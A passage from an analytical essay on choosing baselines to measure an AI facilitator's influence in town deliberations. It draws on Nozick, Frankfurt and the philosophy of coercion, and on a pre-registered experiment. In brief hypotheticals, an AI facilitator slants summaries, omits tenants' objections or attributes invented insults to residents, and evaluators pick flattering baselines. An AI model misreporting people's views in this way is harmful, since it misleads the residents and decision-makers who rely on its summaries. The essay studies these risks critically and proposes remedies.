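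The moral baseline doesn't always take priority. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also do a disagreeable task. If morality requires the supplier not to sell drugs, refusing to sell would leave the addict no worse off than the moral baseline, so by that baseline the proposal would be an offer. Nozick considers it a threat because he takes the usual sale as the baseline in this case.

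The no-AI and human-facilitator baselines are predictive because they describe what would otherwise happen to the residents. A moral baseline would describe how a facilitator ought to treat them, for example by reporting their views accurately and giving each a fair chance to speak. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equates wronging somebody in the relevant sense with making them worse off than the moral baseline.

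The two kinds of baseline can give opposite verdicts on a facilitator. Suppose the town's human facilitators have always left tenants' objections out of their summaries, and the AI does the same. Against the human baseline, the AI's influence is zero, but the tenants still have a complaint, because leaving out their objections is wrong even if it is the usual practice. If a better AI reported the objections accurately and support fell by eight points, it would have caused a large shift from the human baseline without wronging anyone.

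An AI could also wrong a resident without changing anyone's vote, for example by attributing to her an insult she never wrote. That harm would not appear in any influence estimate.

### Where the analogy with coercion breaks down

Coercion works through force or threats, and Kiener distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. An AI that slants its summaries may be misleading residents, but it isn't coercing them, because they can still vote as they like without being punished. The analogy therefore supports using one baseline for what an AI changed and another for whether it did wrong, but not calling the AI coercive.

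Nozick's baselines also concern how well off a person would be, whereas an influence estimate concerns how many people support a proposal. Morality doesn't require 50% of residents to support the charging points, so a moral baseline provides a standard of conduct but no figure to subtract from 56%.

Researchers could get a baseline figure by running groups whose facilitator meets the standard, such as an AI whose summaries residents can correct before anyone relies on them. If those groups averaged 53%, the original AI's failure to allow corrections would have added three points. But several facilitators could meet the standard and still lead groups to different results, so there may be no single correct figure. The three points would also measure only the consequences of the failure, so somebody still has to read what the AI wrote to find out whether there was one.

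Nozick's rule for choosing between baselines is hard to apply to a group. In his example only the slave's preference matters, but residents can disagree about which baseline to use. An opponent of the charging points might prefer one in which the facilitator always starts with the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a related weakness in accounts that rely entirely on the recipient's preference. Workers might like to be paid for doing nothing, but that doesn't make it coercive to tell them they will lose their jobs if they don't work. The town could reduce the problem by asking residents to agree on a standard for facilitators before they know which side it will help.

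What people are used to can also be an unreliable baseline. Harry Frankfurt raised this objection to Nozick's account, according to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer, not threatening them. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the contribution of the person making the proposal. The no-AI baseline is similar because it removes the AI's contribution from the discussion. An AI that helps residents less than last year's version did may be a worse product, but it hasn't necessarily wronged anyone.

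Some philosophers reject moral baselines for deciding what counts as coercion. They argue that a robber who threatens to shoot unless he gets money is coercing someone, and so is a police officer who threatens to shoot unless a suspect drops a gun, even though only the robber acts wrongly. There is a similar reason to define steering without reference to wrongdoing. People who disagree about whether a four-point shift is acceptable can still agree that it happened. If "steering" meant only wrongful shifts, they would have to settle the ethics before they could report the shift as steering.

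The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes Alan Wertheimer's more flexible view that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue in a claim. On his account, deciding whether coercion is wrongful still requires a moral baseline. The same approach makes sense for AI facilitators, but it gives evaluators some freedom to choose the issue that suits them.

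### Choosing a flattering baseline

In the town's case, a company selling the AI could truthfully report that it moves groups by only two points compared with a professional, and an opponent could just as truthfully report that it raises support by ten points compared with a balanced briefing. In the experiment on choosing a city, a seller could say that groups with the AI chose the best city more often than groups with written advice, while a competitor could say that they chose it less often than groups with no help.

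Using several baselines makes a favourable result more likely by luck. Suppose the AI has no effect relative to any of four baselines, and researchers measure its average and the four baseline averages equally precisely. The AI has a 50% chance of scoring above a single baseline named in advance, but an 80% chance of scoring above at least one of the four, because it fails only if its average is the lowest of the five.

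An evaluator can also make an AI facilitator look better by running the baseline badly, for example with untrained human facilitators. An evaluator who wants to report no influence can run so few groups that no difference would be statistically significant.

One remedy is to name the baseline in advance. Alsobay and colleagues did this by pre-registering their study, which means recording the plan before collecting the data. They specified the main outcome, the comparisons between conditions, the number of groups and the rules for excluding groups. In an appendix, they disclosed two small departures from the plan: an extra group in the message condition and a looser check on whether participants had finished.

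Because the plan named fact-sharing as the main outcome, readers can tell that the results about decisions are exploratory. They would also have noticed if the researchers had switched to whichever outcome looked better.

Naming the baseline in advance doesn't guarantee a good one. A company could run small private trials against all four baselines and then pre-register the most flattering. The main outcome also matters because it usually determines how many groups researchers recruit. Alsobay and colleagues planned for enough groups to have a 70% chance of detecting a difference of two facts, but that turned out to be far too few groups to learn much about decisions. The town should therefore choose the baseline and the main outcome itself, and require the company to disclose any earlier trials.

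Reporting several baselines is the other main remedy, because each figure helps readers interpret the others.

Using several baselines makes each comparison less precise unless the town pays for more groups. With 200 groups and one baseline, each condition has 100 groups, and the margin of error is about 2.8 points if results vary between groups with a standard deviation of 10. Dividing the same 200 groups equally between the AI and four baselines leaves 40 in each, and the margin rises to 4.4 points. Giving the AI twice as many groups as each baseline reduces the margin, because every comparison uses the AI groups, but only to about 4.2 points.

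More baselines also give partisans more figures to quote selectively. Averaging the figures wouldn't help. The mean of +4, −2, +10 and +6 is +4.5, but it doesn't correspond to any choice the town could make, and dropping any one baseline would change it.

The two remedies work better together than alone. A town that already hires facilitators could declare the human baseline as its main comparison, because it is deciding whether to replace those people. If it can afford one more condition, unaided groups would be the most useful, since they would show how much the human facilitators themselves influence residents. The town should publish the average and margin of error for every condition, not just the differences, so that people with other questions can calculate the comparisons they need.

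Alsobay and colleagues released all 14,343 messages from their experiment, along with the requests sent to GPT-4o and its replies. Readers can compare the AI's summaries with the members' messages to check whether it misreported what they said, which they couldn't do with averages alone.
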